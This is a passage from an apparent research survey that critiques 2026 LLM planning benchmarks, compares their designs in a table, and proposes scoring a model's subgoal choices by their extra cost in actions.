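Two large benchmarks from 2026 cover tasks that are much more practical than token puzzles. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has problems of more than 30 types, including work schedules, travel routes and hiring plans. A program generates each problem by combining constraints, and it moves to harder constraints when a model solves the problem. The evaluation set has 467 problems, each with a checklist of requirements, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B judges whether an answer meets them.

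GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting met 92.4% of the requirements on average, but met all of them in only 63.2% of the problems. Zhao and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that models make good local decisions without forming a consistent overall plan. But occasional unrelated mistakes could produce a similar gap. A model that independently meets each of six requirements 92.4% of the time would meet all six about 62% of the time.

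The error analysis in PlanningBench also suggests that some failures were slips. Depending on the model, between 61% and 84% of failures fell into a category for wrong calculations and assignments, although this category also includes scheduling and logical errors. The benchmark is useful for testing whether a model can satisfy many constraints at once. But a schedule often has no fixed order of decisions, so it is unclear what lookahead depth would mean for many of the benchmark's problems.

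*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) compares two ways of planning with software tools. The model either writes the whole plan in advance, or sees what has happened so far and gives only the next one to three actions. GPT-4o was correct 19.5% of the time on whole plans and 57.6% on next actions, while GPT-5 scored 74.5% and 77.4%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a complete plan requires more than locally reasonable decisions. That is plausible, but a whole plan also has more chances for error. Three independent decisions, each with 57.6% accuracy, would all be right 19% of the time, which is close to GPT-4o's score on whole plans. So comparing accuracy on single decisions with accuracy on whole plans cannot show whether the model fails because it plans only a short way ahead or because its mistakes accumulate.

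The next table compares six recent benchmarks and tests against the seven rules. "No" means the stated design does not include the rule.

| Benchmark or test | New problems | Renaming | Validator | Difficulty set by lookahead | Balanced cues | Traps | Simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridProbe (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Random only |
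| *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Agent Planning Benchmark (Sun and colleagues) | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| PlanningBench (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| SokoBench (Monti and colleagues) | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Renaming test (Debnath and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

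Several of the partial marks need explaining. GridProbe draws its boards in four visual styles, which changes how the pieces look but not the game. Its Sokoban levels contain dead ends, but Zhang and colleagues did not design them so that the best-looking first push would be wrong. The Agent Planning Benchmark adds irrelevant tools that resemble useful ones, which can mislead even a model that looks far ahead. SokoBench rotates each corridor in four directions, so no direction is correct more often than the others.

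None of the six benchmarks sets difficulty by the lookahead required, balances local cues against the correct first action, or compares models with greedy, retrieval and one-step-lookahead programs. Smaller experiments have done some of this separately. The equal-arm graphs control the required lookahead, and Wang and colleagues looked for traps and compared a greedy policy with a two-step lookahead. A benchmark could combine these features without new methods.

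### Testing the level of planning

The matched pairs do not show whether a model plans in subgoals or in low-level steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) divides agents' planning errors into faulty sub-plans and wrong single actions under a sound plan. This division helps, but the first category includes mistakes such as using the wrong parameter format for one step, so the categories do not cleanly separate choosing a subgoal from reaching it.

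A cleaner test would score choosing a subgoal and planning the steps to reach it in two separate tasks. In the first, the model names a subgoal and a reliable program reaches it. In the second, the experimenters supply a good subgoal, the model writes the low-level steps, and a validator checks them.

A classical planner can score the choice of subgoal. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be the smallest number of actions that leads from *x* to *y*. If the program starts in state *s* and reaches the subgoal in state *u*, and *G* is the final goal, the subgoal's extra cost is

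*d*(*s*, *u*) + *d*(*u*, *G*) − *d*(*s*, *G*).

In the three-block problem, the shortest plan takes six actions. If the model's first subgoal is "C on the table", the program takes two actions to reach it and four more to finish, so the subgoal adds no extra actions. If the first subgoal is "B on C", the program takes two actions to reach it and eight more to finish, so the subgoal adds four extra actions. If the subgoal leads to a dead end, the number of extra actions is counted as infinite.

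"B on C" is part of the goal and therefore a landmark, so a model could correctly identify it as one in a benchmark such as ACPBench Hard. But it is a poor first subgoal, so a test of landmarks does not measure how well a model chooses what to do next.

The score should also depend on the state *u* in which the planner reaches a subgoal, not only on which subgoal it reaches. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) describes a driving problem designed to mislead greedy planners. The quickest way to the first landmark takes the car onto an unsafe route, although a safe route to the goal exists.

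A model could also get a perfect score by naming the result of the next correct action each time. In the three-block problem, "the hand is holding C" adds no extra steps, but it is only one step away. The benchmark should therefore also report *d*(*s*, *u*), the number of low-level steps to each subgoal. A model that plans in subgoals would name subgoals that are several steps away and add few extra steps.
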